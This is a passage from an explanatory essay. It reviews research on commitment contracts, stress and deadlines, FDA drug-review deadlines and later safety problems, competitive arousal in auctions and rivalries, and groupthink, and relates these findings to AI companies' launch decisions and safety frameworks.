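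The last study followed 55 people who had gone at least three weeks without smoking. *Step away from the cookie jar!* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the more confident people made less effort to avoid temptation, and that more of those with inflated confidence had relapsed four months later. Something else about the confident people, such as having more friends who smoked, could also explain this.

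All four samples were small, and most participants were students. No other team seems to have published an attempt to repeat the studies.

Nordgren's thesis contains another study, not included in the article, that is closer to the problem of release rules. Fifty-four men agreed to join a fertility project that would pay them €500 for three weeks of sexual abstinence. Each chose a penalty of up to €30 that he would pay if he failed. Men who had just watched an erotic film chose €7.63 on average, while the calm men, who had watched a fashion show, chose €5.37, about 30% less. The project was fictitious, so nobody learned whether either penalty would have been enough to keep the men abstinent, and the aroused men may have been too cautious.

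If the same is true of companies, launch week is a bad time to decide what a rule should require but a better time to judge how strong it has to be. A company could therefore record how hard people push for exceptions during each launch and consult that record when it next revises its rules.

### Penalties that people choose for themselves

Economists distinguish planners by how well they predict their own time inconsistency. A fully naive planner expects to follow the plan and sees no need for a commitment. A fully sophisticated planner knows exactly how strong the temptation to abandon the plan will be. Many people are probably somewhere in between, aware that they have a problem but underestimating it.

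John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, showed why being in between can be the worst position. Suppose that saving costs someone 60 today and brings a benefit of 100 later. When the day comes, they will count the later benefit at only 40% of its value, so they will save only if not saving carries a penalty of at least 20. What happens depends on the percentage they predict beforehand:

| Predicted weight on the later benefit | Penalty chosen | Result |
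|---|---|---|
| 40% (correct) | 20 | Saves |
| 50% | 10 | Doesn't save, loses 10 |
| 70% | None | Doesn't save, loses nothing |

In John's model, planners choose the smallest penalty that they think will work, so even a slight underestimate makes the commitment fail. A much larger penalty is risky because illness or a lost job might make it impossible to save, and they would then have to pay the penalty anyway. For the same reason, a sophisticated planner who would need a very large penalty may sensibly refuse to commit at all.

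John tested these ideas with 913 people who lived near two branches of a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank's marketers helped them plan how to save for a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs, then offered half of them an account that required regular deposits. Clients who opened one chose a penalty they would pay to charity if they fell three deposits behind. The minimum was 150 pesos, or 250 pesos for larger savings goals.

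Of the 423 people who received the offer, 114 accepted, and about 80% of them chose the lowest penalty allowed. Only 51 completed their plan. The other 63, or 55%, defaulted and lost roughly a day's wage. Still, by the date set in their plans, people who received the offer had on average saved 429 pesos more at the bank than a comparison group, which had saved only 27. That average includes both clients who reached their goal and clients who paid a penalty for nothing.

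John thinks the clients who defaulted had probably chosen penalties too small to change their behavior. Illness or lost income could explain some of the defaults, but emergencies would have caused defaults throughout the savings period, and 35 of the 63 clients who defaulted made no deposit after the first. People who seemed more aware of their own time inconsistency were less likely to open the account, but chose higher penalties if they did. The measure of awareness was rough, however, because it relied partly on a question about how quickly people would be tempted to use ten imaginary restaurant vouchers.

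John also reviewed other experiments with commitment contracts and found that often fewer than half of the people who signed one kept to it. In another Philippine study, smokers agreed to forfeit their savings if they failed a nicotine test after six months, and 66% of them failed. Even so, the offer raised the share of smokers who quit by three percentage points. In a study of data-entry workers, by contrast, workers met their targets about 97% of the time. They chose their own targets, which were modest, but the researchers set the penalty at half a day's earnings. The equivalent for an AI company would be a modest promise with a large penalty set by someone else.

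Wanting a commitment is not good evidence of needing one. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered contracts to 1,248 people in an experiment on gym attendance. Some contracts penalized people for going too rarely and others for going too often, and neither kind offered any financial gain. Many people took a contract to go more, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of them also took a contract to go less, and it is hard to see how the same person could need both.

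Carrera and colleagues concluded that people had only a vague idea of what the contracts were worth to them and often misjudged their own time inconsistency. Whether someone took a contract had little to do with how time-inconsistent they were, or thought they were. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers gave participants information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency. The researchers estimated that the contracts left people worse off overall, and that simply paying people for each visit would have increased attendance by the same amount more efficiently. In 2024, Brodeur reproduced the main results from the original data, without running a new experiment.

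In both the savings and the gym experiments, greater awareness of one's weakness was associated with less demand for commitment. This makes it hard to interpret an AI company's decision to adopt a strict-looking safety framework. The company may have recognized its weakness, or it may have underestimated how much it will want to launch. A company that refuses to adopt one may be naive, or it may know that it would break the rule. Outsiders would learn more by comparing what the company would lose by breaking its rule with what it would gain from an early launch.

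## What time pressure, stress and deadlines do to decisions

A rule with a large penalty is useful only if pressure would otherwise lead the company to a worse decision. A launch date can worsen a decision by leaving too little time to gather evidence. The company with nine days left cannot finish a laboratory study that takes months, even if its staff are calm. The date can also cause acute stress, the short-term reaction of body and mind to a threat or challenge, which may change how people weigh the evidence they have. People may also decide despite their doubts simply because a decision is due.

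Staying calm would solve only the problem of stress. Staff who lack evidence need more time, and staff who are rushing to meet a deadline need a different deadline or a reason to miss it.

### Stress and time pressure in the laboratory

*Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 data sets with 1,829 participants in total. In a typical experiment, researchers put some people under stress, for instance by having them give a speech to unfriendly judges, and then compared their choices in a gambling game with those of an unstressed group. Stressed people took more risks, pursued rewards more and made worse choices. The overall effect was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. This means the average stressed person showed these tendencies more strongly than about 57% of unstressed people, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. The effect was 0.26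 in games where chasing rewards was a losing strategy and almost zero in the others.

Stress also affects executive functions, the mental abilities people use to control their thinking and behavior. *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*, a meta-analysis by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), found that stress impaired working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between tasks or rules by about 0.3. However, it seemed to make people slightly better at stopping themselves from acting. The stress in these experiments lasted minutes, while a launch can keep people under pressure for weeks.

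Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people take more risks. *Tempus Fugit* (Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann, 2013) found that time pressure made people more cautious about gambles when they could only lose money, but did not change their caution when they could only win it. In *The Effect of Fast and Slow Decisions on Risk Taking*, Kirchler and colleagues (2017) tested more than 1,700 people in three countries, making some answer within seven seconds and others wait before answering. The hurried group took more risks with losses, the opposite of the earlier result, and somewhat fewer with gains, and its answers were less consistent.

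In the earlier example of a release team, pressure always pushed toward release. These experiments support the prediction that hurried people will make more errors, but they give weaker support for predicting the direction of those errors.

### Experts who decide at speed

Some people decide well with almost no time. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. In more than 80% of the decisions they examined, the commanders had recognized a familiar type of situation and thought of an action that usually worked, without comparing options. If they had time, they imagined how the action would turn out before giving the order. But the interviews relied on the commanders' memories, and nobody could check whether a slower decision would have been better.

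Expertise partly protects people from time pressure. Researchers can test this in chess by rating the moves. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) found that very strong players' moves were only slightly worse in games that allowed a few seconds per move, while weaker players' moves declined more. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a computer to examine grandmasters' games and found more and larger errors in the faster ones.

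Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who was known for studying errors in intuition, to establish when people can trust an expert's quick judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen next, and that the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel just as sure when neither requirement is met.

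An AI launch team has had little practice, and it may take a long time to find out what harm a model has done. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more practice deciding whether companies may sell new drugs, but it also gets slow feedback. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. A new safety problem emerged for 71 of them, typically about four years after approval.

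### The FDA's review clock

Drug approval is one of the best places to study how deadlines affect institutions. The FDA has repeatedly had to judge whether a product with uncertain dangers is ready for the public. Its deadlines took effect on a known date, so researchers can compare its decisions before and after.

For two decades before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it wanted to review a drug, and patients and manufacturers complained about the delays. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would work to deadlines. These were six months for priority drugs, which offer an important improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for standard ones. A 1997 law cut the standard limit to ten months.

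The agency aimed to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that missing this target would have put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. A late drug could no longer count toward the target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry its review.

The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out the current terms. The limits for new drugs are still ten and six months, but they now start 60 days after the company submits its application. The agency must "review and act", and a refusal counts as acting, so the deadline does not formally favor approval. If the company submits major new evidence, the FDA may extend the deadline by three months, but only once per review. A proposal for 2028 to 2032, described in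 Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), would also let the agency grant this extension to resolve problems that inspectors find at a factory.

### Do drugs approved at the deadline cause more harm?

The deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the rate at which the agency approved drugs still under review. Under the six-month limit, the rate for priority drugs was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen more than 90% from the sixth-month rate. The table gives the rates for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline.

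| Month of review | No deadline | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 7.77 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 11.70 | 3.80 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.79 |

When the deadline moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, the peak moved too, and it is hard to think of a cause other than the deadline.

Whether the rush made drugs less safe is much more controversial. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new boxed warning, the most serious kind of warning on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

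The FDA found mistakes in the 2008 study's data and published its own counts, which showed 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 226 at other times. Companies withdrew 5.7% of the first group and 2.7% of the second for safety reasons. New boxed warnings were added to 11.4% of the first group and 8.4% of the second. Both differences were in the same direction as the study's findings, but both could easily have arisen by chance.

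Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings and accused the FDA of missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported in July 2008 that the corrected rates were 15% for approvals near the deadline and 5% for approvals at other times.

The two sides agree about the drugs approved near the deadline. Counting each drug on the FDA's lists once gives 13 of 88 with a warning or withdrawal, which is also 15%. They disagree about the other drugs, where the FDA's lists give 23 of 226, or 10%, while Carpenter's 5% implies about 11. At least seven of the FDA's 23 are antidepressants or antipsychotics whose warnings applied to a whole class of drugs. Those warnings are weak evidence of how carefully the FDA reviewed any one drug.

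With so few cases, decisions about what to count can change the result. Withdrawals are especially rare. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that companies or regulators withdrew only 1.4% of a later sample of 560 drugs for safety reasons. Quick approvals also aren't necessarily the ones near the deadline. The FDA's "other" approvals include Orlaam, which the agency approved 18 days after receiving the application and which was off the market ten years later.

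In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues analyzed 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, the manufacturer's experience, priority status and how many drugs for the same disease already existed. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise, since its standard error implies a range from about 1.5 to more than 30. These drugs also had more safety alerts, but the researchers found no clear difference in how often companies stopped selling a particular dosage form.

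In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli disputed this result as well. They wrote that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Other work by FDA officials also found no link. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal database of 219 drugs. Of these, 11 had been withdrawn and 30 had received new boxed warnings. How close a drug came to its deadline did not help predict either outcome, as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*. The officials concluded that reviewers probably could not have detected these problems with the data available before approval. If they are right,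 an extra month with the same application would not have helped reviewers find them.

Downing and colleagues got a different result the same year. Drugs that the FDA approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems (plausible range 1.2 to 3.1). Downing and colleagues counted a wider set of problems than the FDA officials did, and nearly half were safety communications that did not lead to a boxed warning or a withdrawal. They also included biologics, medicines made from living cells or organisms, while the FDA officials studied only small-molecule drugs. Either difference could explain the conflict.

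Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the usual rate of problems, so speed itself was not a warning sign. Reviewers probably finish reviewing straightforward drugs early and still have questions about difficult ones when the deadline approaches. If so, drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems later even if nobody had hurried.

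There are two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. First, the drugs the FDA approves after the deadline are presumably the most difficult, but these studies put them in the comparison group, which should raise that group's rate of problems. Second, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and again found more problems among those approved near the deadline. But much else about medicine and drug monitoring had changed between the two periods.

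That is also why simple comparisons of drugs approved before and after the 1992 act are weak evidence. FDAnews reported on a study in which 21.2% of drugs approved before the act, and 26.7% of those approved after it, eventually received a boxed warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons. The advocacy group Public Citizen, whose adviser Sidney Wolfe worked on the study, cautioned that it could not establish that faster approval caused the difference.

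### Surges in December

Regulators also hurry before dates that have no legal significance. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose in the last third of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but neither holiday had this effect elsewhere.

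None of these countries formally judges its regulator by the number of drugs approved in a calendar year, as far as Cohen and colleagues could tell. The FDA reports its approvals by fiscal year, which ends in September, so an annual target would produce a surge then. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a natural break.

The study measured safety using reports of suspected side effects submitted by doctors, patients and manufacturers in the United States and Europe. It compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than the others in both places, although the American estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. For drugs approved at the end of a month, the increase was about 24% in the United States but only about 8% in Europe. December drugs did even worse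 in years when December accounted for an unusually large share of approvals.

Popular drugs attract more reports, whether or not they are dangerous, because more people take them. Cohen and colleagues accounted for market size in the American data, and the pattern remained. They also considered whether regulators might save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, chemically or in how they worked, and had not spent longer under review.

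Cohen and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that manufacturers had timed their weakest applications to reach busy reviewers in December. They worked out when each American drug would have received its decision if the FDA had made every decision exactly on its deadline. Drugs due in December had no more reports than others. The excess appeared only among drugs actually approved that month, which suggests that it was caused by the timing of the decision and not by the applications.

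This is better evidence than the deadline studies provide, because drugs approved in late December are less likely to be unusually difficult cases than drugs approved near a deadline. But a report of a side effect does not establish that the drug caused it. The researchers' lowest estimate, 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, assumes that the extra reports reflect real harm from hurried reviews. They also could not measure how much patients gained from getting drugs sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, hurrying in December could even bring them closer to the right standard.

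### Worse judgment or less checking

The objections to Carpenter's work concern safety and do not challenge the finding that approvals bunch before deadlines. The link between those approvals and later harm is plausible but unsettled. Researchers outside the FDA have found it in overlapping sets of drugs, while FDA officials have twice failed to find it. The December results do not depend on the disputed counts, but no study of them has settled what side-effect reports can prove.

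If hurried approvals do cause harm, the most likely reason is that reviewers check less. Reviewers usually settle a drug's label, including its warnings and recommended doses, late in the process. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 government survey in which FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush this work and left too little time to consult outside experts. In their own data, the FDA was less likely to consult an expert committee about drugs that had a deadline. It may also have consulted committees less often about drugs approved just before the deadline, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. Having less time to work on a label would make it worse even if the reviewer's judgment stayed sound.

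None of these studies measured reviewers' stress or gave the same application to hurried and unhurried reviewers, so they cannot show whether pressure changes how reviewers read the evidence. The reviewers may also have responded sensibly to their incentives, because a missed deadline is immediately obvious to everyone, while a mistaken approval may take years to be discovered, if it ever is. This explanation works less well for December, when no fees depend on finishing, although the FDA does publicize how many drugs it approves.

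The FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug is itself a precommitment. The FDA and the drug industry negotiate it years ahead and record it in a document commonly called the "commitment letter". The deadline limits how long the FDA may take but does much less to protect the amount of checking, so reviewers who run short of time can check less. An AI company makes the same kind of rule when it promises a launch date without also committing to the tests that must come first.

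Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the damage. A regulator could cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months. Or it could hold back drugs that it approves just before a holiday or the end of the year, and review them again in January before any patient receives them.

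## How rivalry drives risk-taking

An AI company about to launch a model usually has both deadlines and competitors, and some researchers argue that this combination can make people forget what they are competing for. FDA reviewers also work to deadlines, but they have no competitors.

*Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000) describes an auction of a $20 bill that the management professor Keith Murnighan held for a class of executives. The highest bidder would get the bill, but the second-highest would also have to pay their bid. Two executives kept bidding until one of them bid $2,000. The winner lost $1,980 and the other lost $1,950. The winner later blamed ego and "competitive juices".

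The auction's unusual rules explain part of this overbidding. Someone who has bid $19 loses all of it by stopping, so bidding $21 for a $20 bill makes sense if the other person then gives up. Ordinary auctions, in which only the winner pays, are a better test of whether rivalry drives overbidding.

### The competitive-arousal model

*Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making* (Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) proposes that bidders exceed the limits they set beforehand because of competitive arousal, a tense, excited state in which beating the other bidder matters more to them than getting the item at a good price. In this state, they take in less information and fall back on habits or simple rules. In the model, arousal is produced by rivalry (especially with only one or two opponents left), time pressure, and an audience. All three tend to be strongest at the end of an auction,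 when few bidders remain, everyone is watching them, and they have seconds to respond.

The early evidence came from fiberglass cows. Chicago displayed them on its streets in the summer of 1999 and then auctioned them for charity.

| Auction | Cows | Average estimate | Average price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 75 | $3,217 | $18,051 | $65,000 |
| Live | 65 | $4,081 | $32,300 | $110,000 |

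These prices alone don't show that anyone got carried away. The auctioneers' estimates may have been too low, and buyers may have wanted to give more to charity. Live bidders, who had an audience, exceeded the estimates by more, but they bid on different cows.

Ku summarizes Malhotra and Murnighan's analysis of when bidders exceeded their own limits. Rational bidders would do so only for a strategic reason, such as learning from other people's bids. If bidders were reluctant to waste the effort they had already made, those who had spent longest in the auction would be the most likely to go over. Under the competitive-arousal model, bidders would go over near the end, against a few remaining rivals. The data gave considerable support to the competitive-arousal explanation, some to reluctance to waste effort, and little to rational bidding.

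The 2005 paper also included an experiment, described in Scientific American's *Meeting Your Match*, in which participants imagined bidding for a unique item with a limit of $150. In the final round, some faced one other bidder and others faced eight. All then learned that a competitor had bid $150. Those with a single opponent rated themselves as much more excited and anxious, and were far more likely to bid above the limit. But participants spent no real money, and the experiment measured arousal only by self-report.

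*The desire to win* (Malhotra, 2010) examined the shift in people's aims directly. Bidders in online auctions reported a stronger desire to win when rivalry and time pressure coincided, even when winning was costly and brought no strategic advantage. Malhotra then varied the wording of emails telling people they had been outbid. Emails that emphasized winning led to more bids, but again only when both conditions were present. In a third study, conducted in a laboratory, the desire to win statistically accounted for the effect of rivalry and time pressure on overbidding. These results support the last part of the model better than the middle, because Malhotra measured what people wanted but not how aroused they were.

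### Measuring arousal in the body

Other researchers have measured arousal physically. In *Auction Fever*, Adam, Ku and Lux (2019) gave German students a symbol-matching task before an auction. One group worked under time pressure, competed for money and listened to energizing music. The other had an easier task, more time and soothing music. Chest straps recorded the students' heartbeats, which confirmed that the first group was more aroused. Each student then made one secret bid for each of two jars of coins.

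The aroused students bid about half a standard deviation more. Final prices were €0.46 higher for a jar worth €2.37 and €0.96 higher for one worth €11.85, but the price difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had assigned students to the groups at random and kept the bidding calm, so this is good evidence that arousal can raise bids even when something other than the bidding causes it. Bidders in a later experiment were unaware of the effect.

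Arousal does not always lead people to take more risks. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson assigned 115 people to play a card game with or without competition. Those who competed were more physically aroused, but on average they took no more risks than the others.

### Rivals with a history

One possible reason is that the competitors in that experiment meant little to each other. Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw, in *The Psychology of Rivalry*, distinguish ordinary competition, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, from rivalry, which depends on the relationship between particular opponents. An opponent is a rival if beating them matters more than beating someone else with the same money and reputation at stake. Rivalries tend to develop between similar, evenly matched opponents who meet repeatedly. They can be one-sided and persist long after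 the contests that caused them. The basketball player Larry Bird said he began each day by checking how his rival Magic Johnson had played.

If this is right, two equally dangerous competitors could provoke different decisions. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with every regular-season National Football League game from 2002 to 2010. The study identified rivals using a list from the league's website, counts of web pages and votes by knowledgeable fans.

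American football teams face two clear choices between caution and risk. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one point, which worked 98.6% of the time, or try for two points with another play, which worked 45.7% of the time. A team also has four attempts to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth it usually kicks, because a failed attempt to advance gives the opponent the ball in a better position.

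Teams tried for two points after 6.7% of touchdowns against rivals and 4.9% against other opponents. On fourth down, they went for it 13.0% of the time against rivals and 12.1% against others. These figures are adjusted for the score, the time left, the teams' rankings and other features of the game. The link between rivalry and risk-taking appeared only after the researchers also adjusted for lasting differences between teams and between seasons.

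Nobody measured the coaches' arousal, and the extra risks were not necessarily mistakes. A kick after a touchdown was worth 0.99 points on average and a two-point attempt was worth 0.91, so the riskier choice lowered the expected score only slightly, and in some situations it would have been the better choice.

The laboratory follow-up did measure arousal. To and colleagues recruited University of Arizona students who felt strong rivalry toward Arizona State. Each met an opponent who secretly worked for the researchers and wore a hat from either Arizona State or Colorado, which Arizona fans don't consider much of a rival. They spent five minutes writing about the relationship between the two universities and then played a card game. Of the 32 face-down cards, 30 were worth 10 points each, and either of the other two would wipe out the player's score for the round. Players could stop turning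 over cards whenever they liked, and whoever had the most points after five rounds would win an extra dollar.

The researchers rigged four of the rounds so that the bad cards came up only near the end, which let them see how many cards people would choose to turn over. Students facing the Arizona State fan turned over about 20 cards per round, compared with 17 for the others. In an unrigged round, a player who wanted the highest average score should have stopped after 10 or 11. By that standard both groups took too much risk, and rivalry increased it, although a contest for the highest total can justify some extra risk.

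Average heart rate rose from 80 to 88 beats per minute in the rivalry group and from 81 to 84 in the other group. Students whose heart rate rose more also took more cards. Skin conductance, which increases as people sweat, was also higher in the rivalry group but did not predict how many cards people took. The heart-rate measurement included the game itself, so taking risks may have raised heart rates rather than the reverse. Rivalry also made students focus more on what they could gain, according to a questionnaire they completed after the game, and this focus separately predicted risk-taking. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that rivalry increases risk-taking than that it does so through arousal.

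### Other reasons to pay too much

Bidders can overpay even without excitement. Suppose several oil companies bid for drilling rights worth $100 million to all of them, and their estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 million and $120 million. If each bids its own estimate, the company with the highest estimate will win, paying about $107 million on average with two bidders and $116 million with nine. This is the winner's curse, an idea Thaler (1988) traces to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. The average overpayment grows with the number of bidders, whereas participants in the $150 experiment were more likely to overbid against one opponent than against eight.

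Adam and colleagues cite a study in which 41% of eBay auctions for Amazon gift certificates ended above face value. The winner's curse also can't explain these prices, because a gift certificate's value is printed on it. But the bidders may have forgotten that they could buy the same certificate from Amazon, so they need not have been excited. Lee and Malmendier concluded from their own study of overbidding that limited attention to outside options best explained their results.

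Taking risks can also be sensible for a competitor who is behind. Late in a game, a football team that trails by two points after a touchdown should usually attempt a two-point conversion, because a one-point kick would still leave it behind. A company that trails in a technology race may have a similar reason to take risks. Being behind doesn't explain the football results, which adjust for the score, or the card game results, because the students played before their opponents and so could not be behind. However, rivalry had no detectable effect on fourth-down decisions when a team led by 14 points or more.

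The remaining possibility is that people enjoy winning and knowingly pay for it. According to strategy+business, Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan found that auction winners had fewer regrets than losers, even when the winners had bid more than they intended. It's hard to say that a bidder made a mistake if they are still happy with the purchase a month later. However, bidders who foresaw how much they would enjoy winning could have allowed for it in their limits. Those who went over their limits may have underestimated that enjoyment while they were calm, as the planners did with hunger or embarrassment.

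Enjoyment is also a poor justification for taking a risk when other people would bear the harm. A chief executive may enjoy beating a rival while shareholders or the public suffer the losses.

### What overpaying looks like in firms

Competitive arousal may also lead companies to overpay in takeovers. Boston Scientific overpaid for the medical-device maker Guidant, and Kilduff and colleagues think this was largely because it was bidding against its rival Johnson & Johnson. But people remember such cases because they turned out badly, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Boston Scientific had lost the bidding.

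*Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012), a working paper that was later revised and published, compared the winners and losers of American takeover contests from 1985 to 2012. It focused on the longer half of the contests, in which the bidders seemed to have similar chances of winning. The winners' and losers' shares had moved closely together for three years before the contest, but over the three years after the merger, the winners' shares did 24% worse than the losers'. About two-thirds of the mergers appeared to reduce the buyer's value, and the rest to increase it.

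This suggests that the typical winner's shareholders would have been better off if it had lost, but it is weak evidence for competitive arousal. Malmendier and colleagues didn't measure anyone's emotions, and the contests they focused on lasted from six months to more than two years. Shorter contests showed no significant gap, although the bidders in them were less comparable. Neither the number of bidders nor the premium (the amount paid above the target's market value) predicted how badly the winner did. In the full sample, the premium averaged only about 10% of the buyer's market value, so overpaying alone probably can't explain a 24% loss.

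Debt may partly explain the winners' worse results. Their operating profits kept pace with losers', but their net debt rose from 12% to 20% of the company's value. Executives may also have been overconfident about what they could do with the target, or wanted to run a bigger company. Hostile bids did especially badly, which might fit with rivalry as a cause, but the longer contests included only ten. The effect also seems limited to contests before 2000, in which winners did about 55% worse. Later contests showed no significant loss.

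### Telling arousal from strategy

Competitive arousal in a company's decision is easier to recognize if you know what the company was willing to pay before the contest began. CBS News' *When Winning Is Everything* summarizes advice that Malhotra, Ku and Murnighan gave to executives in 2008. A company that expects its takeover bid to make headlines should work out its highest price before the news gets out, including anything it would pay for strategic reasons, such as eliminating a competitor. If its executives later exceed that price without having learned anything new about the deal, strategy is a poor explanation for the higher bid. However, a rival's bid can provide new information if the rival knows something about the target.

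To and colleagues similarly suggest that financial traders with rivals could fix their maximum investments in advance, but did not test whether this works. The bidders who got carried away in Chicago also had limits, but nothing held them to those limits.

A company may also be acting on rivalry rather than strategy if it reacts more strongly to a familiar rival than to an unfamiliar company with an equally good product, since both would threaten its sales to the same degree. To see how the decision looks without the excitement, the company can give the same facts to someone who took no part in the contest.

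The chief executive with nine days left already expects a competitor to launch in the same week. Suppose the company has taken this into account and decided to wait for the laboratory study, but then launches within hours of the competitor's announcement. If the competing model is no better than expected, competitive arousal is a plausible explanation. If the model is much better than anyone expected, the launch could be strategic, because waiting would now hurt the company more than it had planned for.

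## Groupthink and other effects of threat on groups

A chief executive who wants to launch early in response to a rival's announcement usually has to discuss it with colleagues. They may notice a risk the executive has overlooked. But they may also be so eager to agree, or so worried about the same rival, that nobody objects.

After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, President John F. Kennedy asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" The psychologist Irving Janis took up the question in *Groupthink*. He looked for the answer in how Kennedy's advisers behaved as a group, ruling out stupidity because they were among the most talented people ever to serve in an American government.

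### Janis's causal chain

Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining their options realistically. He called this groupthink, a deliberate echo of George Orwell's "doublethink". Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the theory as a chain:

1. The group is cohesive, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. Other conditions make groupthink more likely. The group may be insulated from outsiders, have a leader who pushes a preferred option, lack methodical procedures, or consist of people with similar backgrounds. An external threat may also put it under stress, with little hope of a better solution than the leader's.
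2. Members start to seek agreement for its own sake.
3. Symptoms appear. Members feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents, keep doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters, believe that everyone agrees, and shield the group from bad news.
4. The decision process suffers. The group considers few options, searches poorly for information, ignores the risks of its favorite and makes no backup plans.
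5. The decision will probably turn out badly.

At the company with nine days left, a biologist might say nothing about the worrying test result because everyone else seems satisfied. If several colleagues are doing the same, the team will think it is unanimous when it isn't.

Janis developed the theory from four American failures: the Bay of Pigs invasion, the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example.

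### Testing the theory on history

In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues examined Janis's seven cases and three others he had suggested. They used a standard set of descriptions to record how each group had worked, according to books and articles about it. They then compared the results with the patterns they would expect from groupthink and from careful deliberation.

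*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, reports that all seven of Janis's classifications held up. Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fitted the groupthink pattern. The American military rescue missions for the crew of the ship Mayaguez and for hostages in Iran did not.

Tetlock and colleagues also tested the causal links in the groupthink model. Insulation, directive leadership and other faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted agreement-seeking. Agreement-seeking predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which predicted a defective decision process. But cohesion and a stressful situation predicted agreement-seeking only weakly, and the link from stress matters most to the argument that pressure impairs judgment.

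An earlier study by McCauley, which Esser also describes, helps explain this result. McCauley split the missile crisis into two decisions, making eight in all, and found that every one involved a cohesive group under external threat, so neither cohesion nor threat could explain why some of the decisions were good. The sample had no groups that weren't under threat for comparison, so the study doesn't show that threat is harmless.

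McCauley also concluded that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions had agreed in public without being convinced. A written release threshold could help people in that position, since they could point to the rule instead of challenging their leader's judgment. It would be less useful to a team that sincerely shared a mistaken belief about whether the model met the threshold.

Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that appeared over the following 25 years cast doubt on Janis's account of both decisions. They suggest that Kennedy and President Lyndon Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, above all the risk of political losses and damage to their reputations. Preserving harmony among their advisers seems to have mattered less than Janis thought. The decisions may still have been seriously flawed, but a better-run meeting would not have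 removed the political incentives. Better-run meetings would likewise not remove an AI company's incentive to race its competitors.

### The trouble with studying disasters

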